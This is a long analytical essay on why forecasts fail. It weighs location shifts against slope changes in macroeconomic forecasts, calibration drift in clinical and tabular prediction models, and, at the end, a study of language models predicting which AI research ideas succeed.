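If a location shift caused a failure, most of the errors should have the same sign, so that bias accounts for much of the average squared error. The failure should mostly disappear when the forecaster removes the model's constants and keeps its slopes. There should also be evidence of the shift besides the bad forecasts, such as a new law that took effect at the right time. The UK M1 failure meets all three conditions. But one case cannot show that shifts are the main cause, and neither can a handful of cases if economists chose them because they fit the theory.

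### Output and unemployment after 2008

In their 2016 overview, Castle, Clements and Hendry compared forecasts of UK output growth and unemployment around the Great Recession. For output growth, they estimated models on quarterly data from 1958 to 2007 and made 14 one-quarter-ahead forecasts from early 2008 to mid-2011 (13 for the models that included inflation and interest rates). For unemployment, they used annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast each year from 2009 to 2014.

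They used vector autoregressions for both series, with and without extra terms for past breaks. They then differenced these models without changing the slopes. For forecasts one period ahead, this is the same as adding the model's latest error to its next forecast. Forecasters call this an intercept correction and have used it for decades.

The table gives errors in percentage points. A negative average means the forecasts were too high. Output growth is measured over the previous four quarters.

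| Method | Output growth: average error | Output growth: root mean squared error | Unemployment: average error | Unemployment: root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The same, differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
| With terms for past breaks | −1.95 | 2.62 | −0.09 | 0.79 |
| The same, differenced | −0.10 | 1.19 | −0.19 | 1.13 |
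| "No change" rule | −0.11 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Differencing nearly halved the error for output growth and made the unemployment forecasts worse, as the theory predicts if output growth had a location shift and unemployment did not. Of the 13 methods, the most accurate for output growth was an equation that used only past output growth, with an intercept correction. The correction reduced the equation's average error from −1.13 to −0.10 and its root mean squared error from 1.65 to 0.98. The "no change" rule, which has no estimated slopes, did much worse than the corrected equation. So the slopes from before 2008 were still useful, and the constants had caused much of the error.

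Bias made up about four-fifths of the mean squared error for M1, but only 36% for the vector autoregression of output growth and 47% for the single equation. Differencing the vector autoregression also reduced the scatter around the average error from about 1.6 to 1.1, but after one lasting shift, differencing should have increased the scatter. Growth collapsed and then recovered, and fourteen quarters are too few to tell whether its mean moved down and back up or several large shocks in the same direction hit a series whose long-run mean hardly changed.

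UK unemployment rose surprisingly little in the 2008–2009 recession, from 5.5% to 8%, even though output fell by 6%. In the recession of the early 1990s, output fell by only 2% and unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. In Castle, Clements and Hendry's long-run relation, unemployment is 5% when the real interest rate equals output growth, and it rises by one point for each point by which the interest rate is higher. The Bank of England cut its rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to lower long-term rates, so real interest rates fell along with growth, and the effects of the two falls on unemployment roughly cancelled out.

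When they instead predicted unemployment from output growth alone, using data from 1990 to 2008, the model forecast a large rise that did not happen. By their account, the forecast failed because the mean of output growth had shifted, even though the mean of unemployment had not.

The unemployment half of the comparison is a weak test because it has only six forecasts. The standard for failure was also lenient, because it was based on the models' past errors over 144 years that included two world wars. Castle, Clements and Hendry also looked at 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when unemployment did shift, and found that methods that adapt quickly did best. They picked those years because breaks were under way, so the result shows which methods cope with shifts but not how often shifts occur.

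### The Norges Bank contests

Norges Bank's model forecast well over twelve quarters, but a simple rule more often gave the most accurate forecasts over shorter periods. The rule predicts that a variable will grow as fast as it did in the same quarter a year earlier. In *Error-correction versus differencing in macroeconometric forecasting* (1998), Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen estimated every model on data up to the end of 1991 and forecast 43 variables. They also tested two versions of the Bank's model without its long-run relations, and a set of equations using only each variable's own past. Their original counts show a less sharp reversal between the shorter and longer periods than Hendry's summary does.

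| Forecast period | Bank's model: first places | Bank's model: last places | Simple rule: first places | Simple rule: last places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1994, from one start | 24 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1992 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 1993 | 17 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| 1994 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 8 |

Across the three one-year contests, the rule came first 39 times and the Bank's model 37 times. But the rule also came last 29 times, and the Bank's model 12 times. Eitrheim and colleagues concluded that neither approach dominates.

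The average interest rate on bank loans behaved much as Clements and Hendry's theory predicts. It fell from 13.4% in 1992 to 10.6% in 1993 and 8.2% in 1994. In forecasts starting in 1993, the Bank's model kept predicting rates that were too high, while a version that Eitrheim and colleagues had rebuilt in differences was accurate for most of the period. The Bank's model had recovered by 1994, which Eitrheim and colleagues took as a sign that the shift had been temporary.

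The rebuilt version also forecast unemployment better over the full twelve quarters, but for a different reason. Its unemployment equation hardly used its inflation forecasts, so their large errors had little effect. Differenced models can therefore forecast better even when the variable they predict has not shifted.

Over twelve quarters, a cruder version of the Bank's model did worst of all the methods, including the simple rule. Eitrheim and colleagues had made this version by deleting the long-run relations and re-estimating the remaining coefficients without rebuilding the equations. A shift in an equilibrium mean could not harm it, yet it came last for 27 of the 43 variables. Over these three years, leaving out the long-run relations did more damage than any shifts in those relations. The poor forecasts may not count as forecast failure, because the cruder version had also fitted the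 past less well. For example, the typical residual in the consumer price equation rose from 0.36% to 0.46%.

### What competitions can show

In forecasting competitions, many methods predict the same large collection of series. Simple methods often do well, and Clements and Hendry see this as support for their theory, because some of these methods adapt quickly after a shift. Exponential smoothing, for example, forecasts with a weighted average of past values in which recent values count most. If a variable jumps from 10 to 14 and stays there, and the newest value gets a weight of 0.3, the errors are 4, 2.8, 1.96 and so on, while an equilibrium-correction model would keep missing the new level.

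But simple methods have other advantages. In *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) attribute part of these methods' success to being less prone to overfitting. They also note that the best entries in the M4 competition combined forecasts from several methods. Averaging helps when a shift affects the methods differently, but it also cancels unrelated errors when nothing has shifted. In the UK output comparison, the average of the other methods never came first or second.

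Comparing two equally simple rules doesn't isolate the effect of shifts either. In a stable series with no shifts, always predicting the latest value gives a smaller average squared error than always predicting the mean whenever the correlation between neighbouring values is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the error is only a fifth as large.

Attempts to detect breaks have helped less than one might expect if shifts were the whole problem. The Bank of England working paper *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010) found that monitoring for breaks brought little benefit over using the full sample, while methods that gave less weight to older data did better. Late detection could explain the weak result for monitoring even if shifts are common. Giving less weight to older data also helps when slopes change, so the finding doesn't show which kind of change mattered.

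### Productivity and the inflation surge

The UK Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) productivity forecasts are one of the clearest runs of one-sided errors. Twice a year, the OBR forecast output per hour for the following five years. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Castle and Hendry show that it kept predicting a return to the earlier trend long after productivity growth had slowed in the financial crisis, so its forecasts were repeatedly above the actual figures. The IFS's *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025) also describes the forecasts as historically over-optimistic.

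Castle and Hendry replaced the old trend with an estimate from recent data, which reduced the root mean squared error from 3.63 to 1.21 index points. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, recommended this method to a parliamentary committee and said the OBR could adopt it quickly even if its main forecasting system is hard to update. They developed it when the slowdown was already well known, so the size of the improvement partly reflects hindsight, although forecasters could have made the same forecasts at the time.

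In this case average productivity growth shifted, which Hendry considers less dangerous than a shift in an equilibrium mean. He is probably right about next quarter's forecast, but over five years a forecaster who expects productivity to grow by 2% a year when it grows by 0.5% will predict a level almost 8% too high. Productivity is good evidence that an outdated mean growth rate can cause lasting forecast failure. It is weaker evidence about why the rate fell, and Castle and Hendry describe the slowdown as unexplained.

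The inflation surge is harder to assign to one cause. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022, and a month later the European Central Bank forecast 3.2% for the eurozone. Both rates exceeded 9%. The Bank's inflation forecasts have been nearly two percentage points too low since mid-2021, and its wage forecasts almost three, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*.

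Such a run of errors fits a shift that the model left out, but the official explanation also includes mistakes in modelling how the economy responded. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) follows a recommendation by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, that staff pay particular attention to errors that did not come from unexpected changes in the forecast's outside assumptions, such as energy prices. According to Central Banking's *BoE's new forecast evaluation unpacks causes of errors*, the Bank first underestimated inflation because of higher energy and export prices. After inflation peaked, its forecasts were wrong partly because it had not fully modelled knock-on effects such as wage increases.

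Kanngiesser and Willems give more direct evidence of wrong slopes in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, which uses errors in the Bank's forecasts since 2011 to learn about the economy. The forecasts tended to understate how much real wage growth raises inflation. They were also based on too flat a Phillips curve, meaning too weak a link between inflation and slack in the economy.

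A wrong slope can bias forecasts for several quarters if the predictor stays far from its usual level. Suppose energy inflation is 40 points above average for a year, and a model's slope for its effect on consumer price inflation is 0.05 too low. The model's inflation forecasts will then be 2 points too low in every quarter, even if the forecaster knows the energy prices. This error requires both the unusual energy prices and the wrong slope, so a forecaster could describe it as a location shift or as a wrong slope and be partly right either way.

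Castle and Hendry's own forecast for 2022 had a similar problem. In August of that year, they predicted UK inflation of 12.5%, assuming that wages would rise by the full amount of price increases. Wages rose by only 80% of that amount, and inflation was about 10%. The forecast was right that high inflation would not be brief, but it was too high because it overestimated how much wages would respond to prices.

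Castle and colleagues argue that the Bank's slow reaction made its errors worse. Even if they are right, this does not show that the mean had shifted, because quick updating also corrects for a wrong slope. There is also a risk of judging the Bank by what it learned later. *Forecasting for monetary policy* points out that structural change can make forecasts that were reasonable at the time look inefficient afterwards.

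### Predictors that stop working

Research on unstable relations provides the main evidence against treating slope changes as a minor problem. Rossi (2021) reviews many of these studies in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson found instability in a wide range of US macroeconomic and financial series, and found that the coefficients linking inflation to unemployment had changed over time.

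In *Has models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed over time, and when?*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2007) forecast US industrial production and consumer prices a year ahead, using one extra predictor at a time, and compared each model with one that used only past values of the variable being forecast. Most predictors of output growth, including interest rates and stock prices, had stopped improving forecasts by the early 1980s. Most predictors of inflation stopped helping around 1984, when the US economy became much less volatile. For several of the output predictors, an average over the whole period would have hidden the decline, because the good early years outweighed the later ones.

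In a study that Rossi cites, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested models that predict the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. Most models that had worked well in the past, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than predicting the historical average. Rossi found much the same in her yearly data. None of her predictors beat an average over the previous twenty years, though some occasionally beat a "no change" forecast, mainly in the 1950s.

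The historical average did so well that it poses a problem for Clements and Hendry, because it adapts slowly and would do badly after a large shift in the mean. They could reply that returns are so noisy that any shifts are small by comparison, and that a "no change" rule is less accurate because it carries last year's noise forward. This reply defends their theory of what shifts do, but then something other than shifts must explain why the predictors failed.

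The predictors may never have had lasting value, since researchers who search enough data will find some that worked by chance. A real pattern can also disappear because investors exploit it. Rossi mentions evidence that some trading rules stopped working soon after they were published. In that case a slope has changed because people discovered the pattern, and the average return may hardly have moved.

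These studies show that predictive relations change often, but most don't show that the changes cause failure in Clements and Hendry's sense. When a predictor becomes useless, a model that includes it can do worse than its rival even though its errors may be no larger than before. A location shift can also make the model do worse than its rival. If a predictor's mean shifts and its old coefficient no longer applies, the forecasts become biased, but a comparison of squared errors will show only that the predictor stopped helping.

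### Changed performance without changed parameters

Rossi also argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Here she means the parameters that link the outcome to its predictors, and she measures performance by squared error. In one of her examples, the outcome equals a slope times a predictor, plus a shock. The predictor and the shock both average zero, and the forecaster ignores the predictor and always forecasts zero. The expected squared error is

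variance of the shock + slope² × variance of the predictor

If the slope doubles from 1 to 2 while the predictor's variance falls from 4 to 1, the last term stays at 4, so the forecasts are as accurate as before. If the slope stays at 1 and the shock has a variance of 1, raising the predictor's variance from 1 to 4 raises the expected squared error from 2 to 5.

The outcome averages zero throughout these examples, so they contain no location shift. They support Clements and Hendry's argument that a changed slope can be harmless. But the example with rising variance limits their claim about location shifts. If the errors are normally distributed, a 5% test on twenty forecasts would detect the increase in variance about nine times in ten. That would be a forecast failure by their own definition, even though no mean or slope changed.

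How much this weakens the claim depends on how often volatility rises sharply. The best-known lasting change in US macroeconomic volatility was a fall in the mid-1980s, which on its own would have made forecast errors smaller than expected.

Rossi agrees with Clements and Hendry that breaks in deterministic terms, particularly location shifts, harm forecast accuracy the most. She also gives one of the better examples of one-sided errors. The Federal Reserve and professional forecasters both predicted too little US inflation in the 1970s and then too much for two decades after 1980. A standard test over her whole sample did not detect bias, with p-values of about 0.8, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. When she tested shorter periods, she rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased and efficient.

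Rossi disagrees more with Clements and Hendry about what to do next. She advises forecasters to test whether performance has changed rather than test for breaks in parameters, and warns that modelling a break may not improve the forecasts. Besides unstable parameters, she names overfitting and estimation uncertainty as causes of forecast breakdown, both of which Clements and Hendry consider minor. Their evidence on overfitting comes mostly from strict methods for choosing variables, so both views can be right for different ways of building models.

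### Two objections to the inference

Clements and Hendry's claim is about systematic forecast failure, and critics can object that this makes it true by definition. If "systematic" means that the errors keep the same sign, only a change that moves the average outcome relative to the average forecast can cause such failure. A changed slope that doubled the size of the errors in both directions would not count, however much damage it did.

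They can reply that they define forecast failure by the size of errors, not their sign, so the M1 failure could have been all scatter, but it was mostly bias. Systematic failure is also worth studying separately, because one-sided errors can mislead policymakers for years and forecasters can correct them. But that does not make location shifts the main cause of large errors in general, and the output forecasts after 2008 show that much of a failure can lie outside the average error.

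Hendry infers that location shifts must be frequent because forecast failures are frequent, but this assumes that shifts cause most failures, which is the point in dispute. In the unemployment comparison, Castle, Clements and Hendry similarly conclude from the models' good forecasts after 2008 that the many influences on mean unemployment must have roughly cancelled. If a forecast's accuracy is taken as proof of whether the mean moved, no forecast could count against the theory.

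Inferring a location shift from forecast errors is safer when a long run of errors has the same sign, because the algebra rules out most other explanations without relying on the forecasting record. The inference is not safe when the errors are merely large.

Castle, Clements and Hendry also have evidence of shifts that does not depend on forecasts. They searched UK output growth since the 1950s for steps and found many, at dates that match events such as the oil crisis of the 1970s, the recession of the early 1980s, sterling's exit from the European exchange-rate mechanism and the crash of 2008. With about 220 quarters tested at the 0.5% level, chance alone would produce only about one step if the quarters were independent. But they measured growth over four quarters, so neighbouring figures overlap, and a slow swing can look like a step unless the search allows for that overlap. They also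 matched the steps to events afterwards, and with so many events in British history, some of the matches could be coincidental.

Using the term loosely makes the circularity worse. In the Economics Observatory article, Castle and Hendry list shifted means and trends, badly measured starting values and wrong forecasts of outside variables as causes of failure, then call them all "location shifts relative to the pre-existing model". Under this broad usage, the claim that location shifts cause systematic failure is close to a definition. The claim can be tested only if "location shift" means a change in a variable's mean, so that a mistaken figure for last quarter's output counts as a different cause.

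A fairer study would use every forecast that an institution published for a fixed list of variables. Economists would identify the failures with a single test, measure how much of each was bias, and check whether differencing the model without changing its slopes removed that bias. The Norges Bank study covers enough variables to count failures this way, but it ranks the methods by root mean squared error, which does not separate bias from scatter.

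## Base rates and predictor effects in models that predict success

Clements and Hendry's theory is about a series that moves through time, such as the unemployment rate. A model that predicts research success is instead applied to many separate projects, and it gives each one a probability of success based on features such as team size or the result of a pilot study. Doctors have long used models of this kind to predict which patients will die or fall ill, so much of the evidence on how these models go wrong comes from medicine.

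The simplest version works with log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so it is easier to add up effects on that scale:

log-odds of success = base term + predictor effect × feature

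The base term sets the general level of the forecasts, so it corresponds to the equilibrium mean. The predictor effect sets how far a project's features move its forecast from that level, so it corresponds to the slope. As in a linear equation, this match holds only if the feature averages zero, because otherwise changing the effect also changes the general level.

### One change to each term

Suppose the feature is +1 if a project's pilot study went well and −1 if it went badly, and half of all projects are in each group. The base term is −1.39, which corresponds to a 20% chance of success, and the predictor effect is 1. Projects with a good pilot then have log-odds of −0.39, or a 40% chance of success. Projects with a bad pilot have log-odds of −2.39, or an 8% chance.

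Suppose the model has all of this right, and then one thing changes. All research might get harder, lowering the base term to −2.20, which corresponds to 10%. Or the base term might stay the same while the effect reverses to −1, perhaps because pilots now go well mainly for ideas with little left to discover. In both cases the model still forecasts 40% and 8%.

| | Before the change | Base falls to 10% | Effect reverses |
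|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after a good pilot | 40% | 23% | 8% |
| Success rate after a bad pilot | 8% | 4% | 40% |
| Average success rate | 24% | 14% | 24% |
| Ranking (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Average squared error | 0.159 | 0.124 | 0.262 |

The AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Medical researchers often call it the c-statistic.

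When the base term falls, every forecast is too high, but projects with a good pilot are still more likely to succeed. When the pilot's effect reverses, each forecast is off by 32 points and the ranking is exactly backwards. An analyst who compared only the averages would miss this, because the forecasts and the outcomes both average 24%.

If we count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the fall in the base term reduces the average squared error from 0.159 to 0.124, even though every forecast is now biased. The error falls because failures have become more common and the model was already giving low probabilities. A corrected model would have an error of 0.108, but the usual test for forecast failure compares squared errors with past ones, so it would miss the shift. If the base instead rose from 10% to 20%, the squared error of the old forecasts would rise from 0.108 to 0.175, and most of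 that increase would not come from bias. Even a model with the new rates would have an error of 0.159, because outcomes are harder to predict when their probabilities are closer to 50%.

To find bias in predicted probabilities, then, one has to compare them directly with the observed frequencies. Agreement between the two is called calibration. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting the risks of surgery, describes two standard checks. One compares the average forecast with the overall rate of the outcome. The other, the calibration slope, shows whether the forecasts are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, for example near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%.

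These checks roughly separate changes in the model's base term from changes in its predictor effect. After the base term falls, the calibration slope is still 1 and every predicted log-odds is too high by 0.81. After the predictor effect reverses, the slope is −1. If the effect had only halved, the slope would be 0.5 and the AUC would drop from 0.72 to 0.62.

### Where the match with a time series is loose

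In this model, one project's success does not depend on the last one's, so outcomes do not revert to a mean. The full error therefore appears with the first project after the change instead of building up gradually. The most similar model in Clements and Hendry's work is the ordinary regression without dynamics.

The nonlinear relation between log-odds and probability matters more. The same shift in log-odds lowers a 40% forecast by 17 percentage points but an 8% forecast by only about 4. This nonlinearity is also why the average success rate is 24% when the base term corresponds to 20%.

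It also weakens the result that a changed coefficient causes no bias if its feature averages zero. Doubling the predictor effect from 1 to 2 gives success rates of 65% and 3%, which average 34%, so the old forecasts would be 10 points too low on average even though the base term is unchanged. The reversal left the average at 24% only because the two groups were the same size and swapped success rates. If only a fifth of projects had a good pilot, the reversal would raise the average success rate from 15% to 34%.

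### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers sort such changes differently. They call the outcome the label and the features covariates. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, give compact definitions:

- Label shift: the share of successes changes, while the features of successes and the features of failures keep their distributions.
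- Covariate shift: the mix of features changes, while the chance of success for given features stays the same.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: the chance of success for given features changes, while the mix of features stays the same.

Bayes' rule shows what label shift does to the log-odds:

log-odds of success given the features = log(P(features | success) / P(features | failure)) + log(P(success) / P(failure))

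Under label shift, the ratio that involves the features stays the same by definition. Only the last term changes, by the same amount for every project. Label shift therefore changes the base term but none of the predictor effects, however many features there are. The AUC also stays the same, because it compares successes with failures, and the distribution of features within each group hasn't changed.

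A change in the base term does not always mean label shift. In the example, the base term fell while half of the projects still had good pilots. The share of good pilots rose from 83% to 86% among successes and from 39% to 44% among failures, so this is not label shift. For label shift to produce the same fall in the base term, the share of good pilots among all projects would have had to drop to 45%. The strict definition of label shift suits diseases, where the illness causes the symptoms and an epidemic produces more patients who look like the earlier ones. It suits research less well because a field can get harder while the proposals stay the same.

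Covariate shift does not always make forecasts worse. If the share of good pilots rises from 50% to 80%, the average success rate rises from 24% to 34%, and the average forecast of a model that accounts for pilots rises with it. A model that ignored pilots and predicted 24% for everything would be 10 percentage points too low on average. Whether a model adjusts to a shift in the mean depends on which features it includes, as it did for UK money.

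The term "concept shift" covers both changes in the worked example, the lower base rate and the reversed effect, so attributing a model's errors to concept shift does not show which of the two occurred.

Some changes fit none of these definitions. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) imagine a company that predicts which customers will leave. The rate of leaving rises in some US states and falls in others, while leavers and stayers within each state look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, each state's base term moves by its own amount. But if the model includes the customer's state as a feature, the same change is a change in predictor effects. Research fields raise the same difficulty, because a drop in one field's payoff can be described as either a lower base rate for that field or a changed effect of belonging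 to it.

Many researchers also use "label shift" for any change in the overall share of successes. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks age, defines it that way. By that definition, the harmless rise in good pilots is label shift too.

### Clinical models as they age

Medical researchers often test a fixed prediction model on new patients for years, which shows how it performs without updating. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They then tested the models on each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUC of roughly 0.75. But as kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, the models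 overpredicted it.

Davis and colleagues strongly linked the growing overprediction to the changing rate of kidney injury, and linked differences between the types of model to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. This is close to what the log-odds model implies, where a falling base rate biases every forecast and changed predictor effects distort particular ones. However, the overprediction grew mainly in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Some predictor effects also changed even though the AUC was stable.

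EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and its predictions moved even further from the actual death rate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no steady decline.

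The gap between predicted and actual deaths widened more because predictions rose than because deaths fell. Patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the model predicted more deaths, while better surgery and care reduced actual deaths. The chance of death for a patient with given features must therefore have fallen by more than the overall death rate did.

Besides the base term, the effects of some risk factors also changed. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let these effects vary over time. Some, such as the effect of the operation's urgency, stayed fairly stable, but other factors, including poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta, came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed. The original EuroSCORE has now mostly been superseded. According to *Risk Stratification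 in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a revised version followed in 2012, and researchers have recently developed a third to recalibrate the predictions again.

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking. Newer evidence supports this, but it does not point to the base term alone. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged AI systems through 18 to 24 months of routine clinical use. The table compares their performance before deployment with that from the seventh month on.

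| System predicts | AUC | Calibration slope | Rate of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 8.7–9.1% |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 6.4–7.0% |
| A diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 14.2–14.8% |
| Harm within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 11.5–12.0% |

The outcomes stayed about as common as before, but all four slopes fell, which means the forecasts became too extreme. A lower base term cannot lower the slopes. The decline was associated much more with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. If a laboratory result arrives too late for the model to use, the recorded features carry less information about the patient. This looks more like weaker predictor effects, or what the forecast-error taxonomy calls bad starting data, than like a location shift.

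Kopanitsa also reports that calibration usually worsened before ranking did. The two measures have different scales, so this finding calls for some caution. In the worked example, halving the predictor effect halves the calibration slope but lowers the AUC by only 0.10. The scan-reading system's AUC lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing, while its calibration slope fell by 14%, so its ranking arguably suffered more.

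A model can have a good AUC even when its effect sizes are very wrong. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, tested its model on patients from another area. The AUC was close to 0.90, but the calibration slope was 0.30, and about 61 cases occurred for every 100 predicted. Stable ranking with drifting calibration is therefore weaker evidence of a shifted base rate than it first appears, unless the calibration slope also held.

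AUC can fall even when predictor effects stay the same, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026) proposes that lenders rule out this kind of change before they blame a credit model, but has so far used only simulated data.

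Using a model can change the predictor effects as well. If doctors treat the patients with the highest predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the predictors become less strongly associated with illness. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

Outside medicine, a model's ability to rank cases sometimes declines quickly. Lee and colleagues studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, using five school years of data from an online learning platform. The share of correct answers fell from 73% to 66%, and all the models ranked answers less well as they aged. The AUC of a simple model with about 2,000 parameters fell by roughly 0.03, while that of a neural network with 12 million parameters, which treated every exercise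 separately, fell by about 0.17. The number of parameters can't fully explain the difference, since a smaller network of the same type also declined faster than a larger one of a different design. Still, the results suggest that the decline in ranking depends on the model as well as on changes in the world.

### Moving a model to other people and places

Tests on tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records) seem to give conflicting results about which kind of change between training and test data reduces accuracy most. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, ran 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They trained each model on some groups, such as certain schools or regions, and tested it on others. Accuracy fell more where the share of positive outcomes had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. They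 found no clear relation between the loss of accuracy and changes in the features or in how likely a positive outcome was for given features.

This result supports the view that base rate changes cause forecast failure less than it appears to. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" in a loose sense, as they say in a footnote, and they measure accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers, which depends heavily on the base rate. In the worked example, no forecast exceeds 50%, so the model always answers "failure". It is right 76% of the time at first, 86% after the base rate falls, and still 76% after the effect reverses. Because accuracy would miss this complete reversal of the ranking, it is unsurprising that it tracks the share of positive outcomes. The 15 tasks are also a selected sample, since Gardner and colleagues kept only those where the accuracy of standard models changed significantly.

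Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split such a loss into three parts, much as the taxonomy divides a forecast error. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, which is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they trained it, but only 61% in Maryland. To split the loss, they construct a shared population that gives the most weight to kinds of people common in both states.

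| Part of the loss | What Cai and colleagues compare |
|---|---|
| More hard cases | West Virginia's people with the shared population, both with West Virginia's outcomes |
| Changed outcomes for given features | West Virginia's outcomes with Maryland's, both for the shared population |
| Unfamiliar cases | The shared population with Maryland's people, both with Maryland's outcomes |

To find the shared population, Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which state a person comes from, and they give the most weight to people whose state it cannot predict. As with the taxonomy, the split is partly a choice, because the shared population could be defined in other ways, but they found that their conclusions did not depend much on the definition.

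*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 169 moves between places or years in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87% of them, changes in the outcomes for given features accounted for over half of the loss (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The share was 89% for an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, and 100% for taxi trips in New York and Bogotá. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), a version of the same study, extends the work to eight datasets and reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that methods designed to withstand such shifts do no better than ordinary ones.

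The conflict with Gardner and colleagues is smaller than it looks. When the base term falls and the mix of projects stays the same, the share of successes changes, so Gardner and colleagues would correctly record a label shift. The chance of success for given features also changes, so Cai and colleagues' method would correctly attribute the whole loss to that change. But the method would do the same if a predictor's effect reversed, so we can learn little from the 87% about how often predictor effects changed.

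Liu and colleagues suspect that they got their result because the data lack important features that differ from place to place, such as local economic conditions. This explanation fits a shifted base fairly well, because if a missing feature is unrelated to the recorded ones, a change in its average mostly moves the base term, much as the missing interest rate on M1 moved the equilibrium mean for UK money.

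They also looked for the people whose chances of a high income differed most between California and Puerto Rico, and found college graduates in business and education jobs. Graduates in well-paid jobs could show the largest difference even if every predictor, including education and occupation, had the same effect in both places, because a uniform fall in log-odds lowers some probabilities more than others. Lowering everyone's log-odds by 1 takes a 60% chance down to 36%, but a 5% chance only to 2%.

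Most of these comparisons are between places, but forecasters are concerned with changes over time. Liu and colleagues compared different years in only one setting, applying a model of public health insurance from 2010 to data from 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Changes in outcomes among people with the same features explained only 13% of that drop, and most of it came from a change in the mix of people. One example is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 87% applies to forecasting.

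A simple step, similar to Hendry's test of differencing the money equation without changing its slopes, would separate the two kinds of concept shift. An analyst adds a single constant to all of the old model's log-odds, choosing the constant that best fits the new cases. In the worked example, a constant of −0.81 fully corrects the forecasts after the base falls. After the effect reverses, the best constant is zero, so the forecasts do not improve.

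## Which change would hurt learned research judgment more

How much each kind of change would hurt depends on what people ask the model to predict. A fall in the base payoff rate would stop a model that sets budgets from working, though a model that only ranks projects can survive it. So far, people have mostly asked models to compare ideas.

### What current systems predict

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave language models descriptions of two AI research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared the two ideas, and the winner was the one that did better on more of the benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool to search for related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, while models without this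 training did about as well as chance.

At least one idea in each test pair came out after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, and the search tool returned nothing later than that date. The system was therefore predicting new results, though only about a year ahead. On 45 pairs from natural language processing, it got 29 right, while majority votes of five experts got 22. The best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have got 27, so the system's lead over people was only a few pairs. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it got 21 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy from about 47% to 78%.

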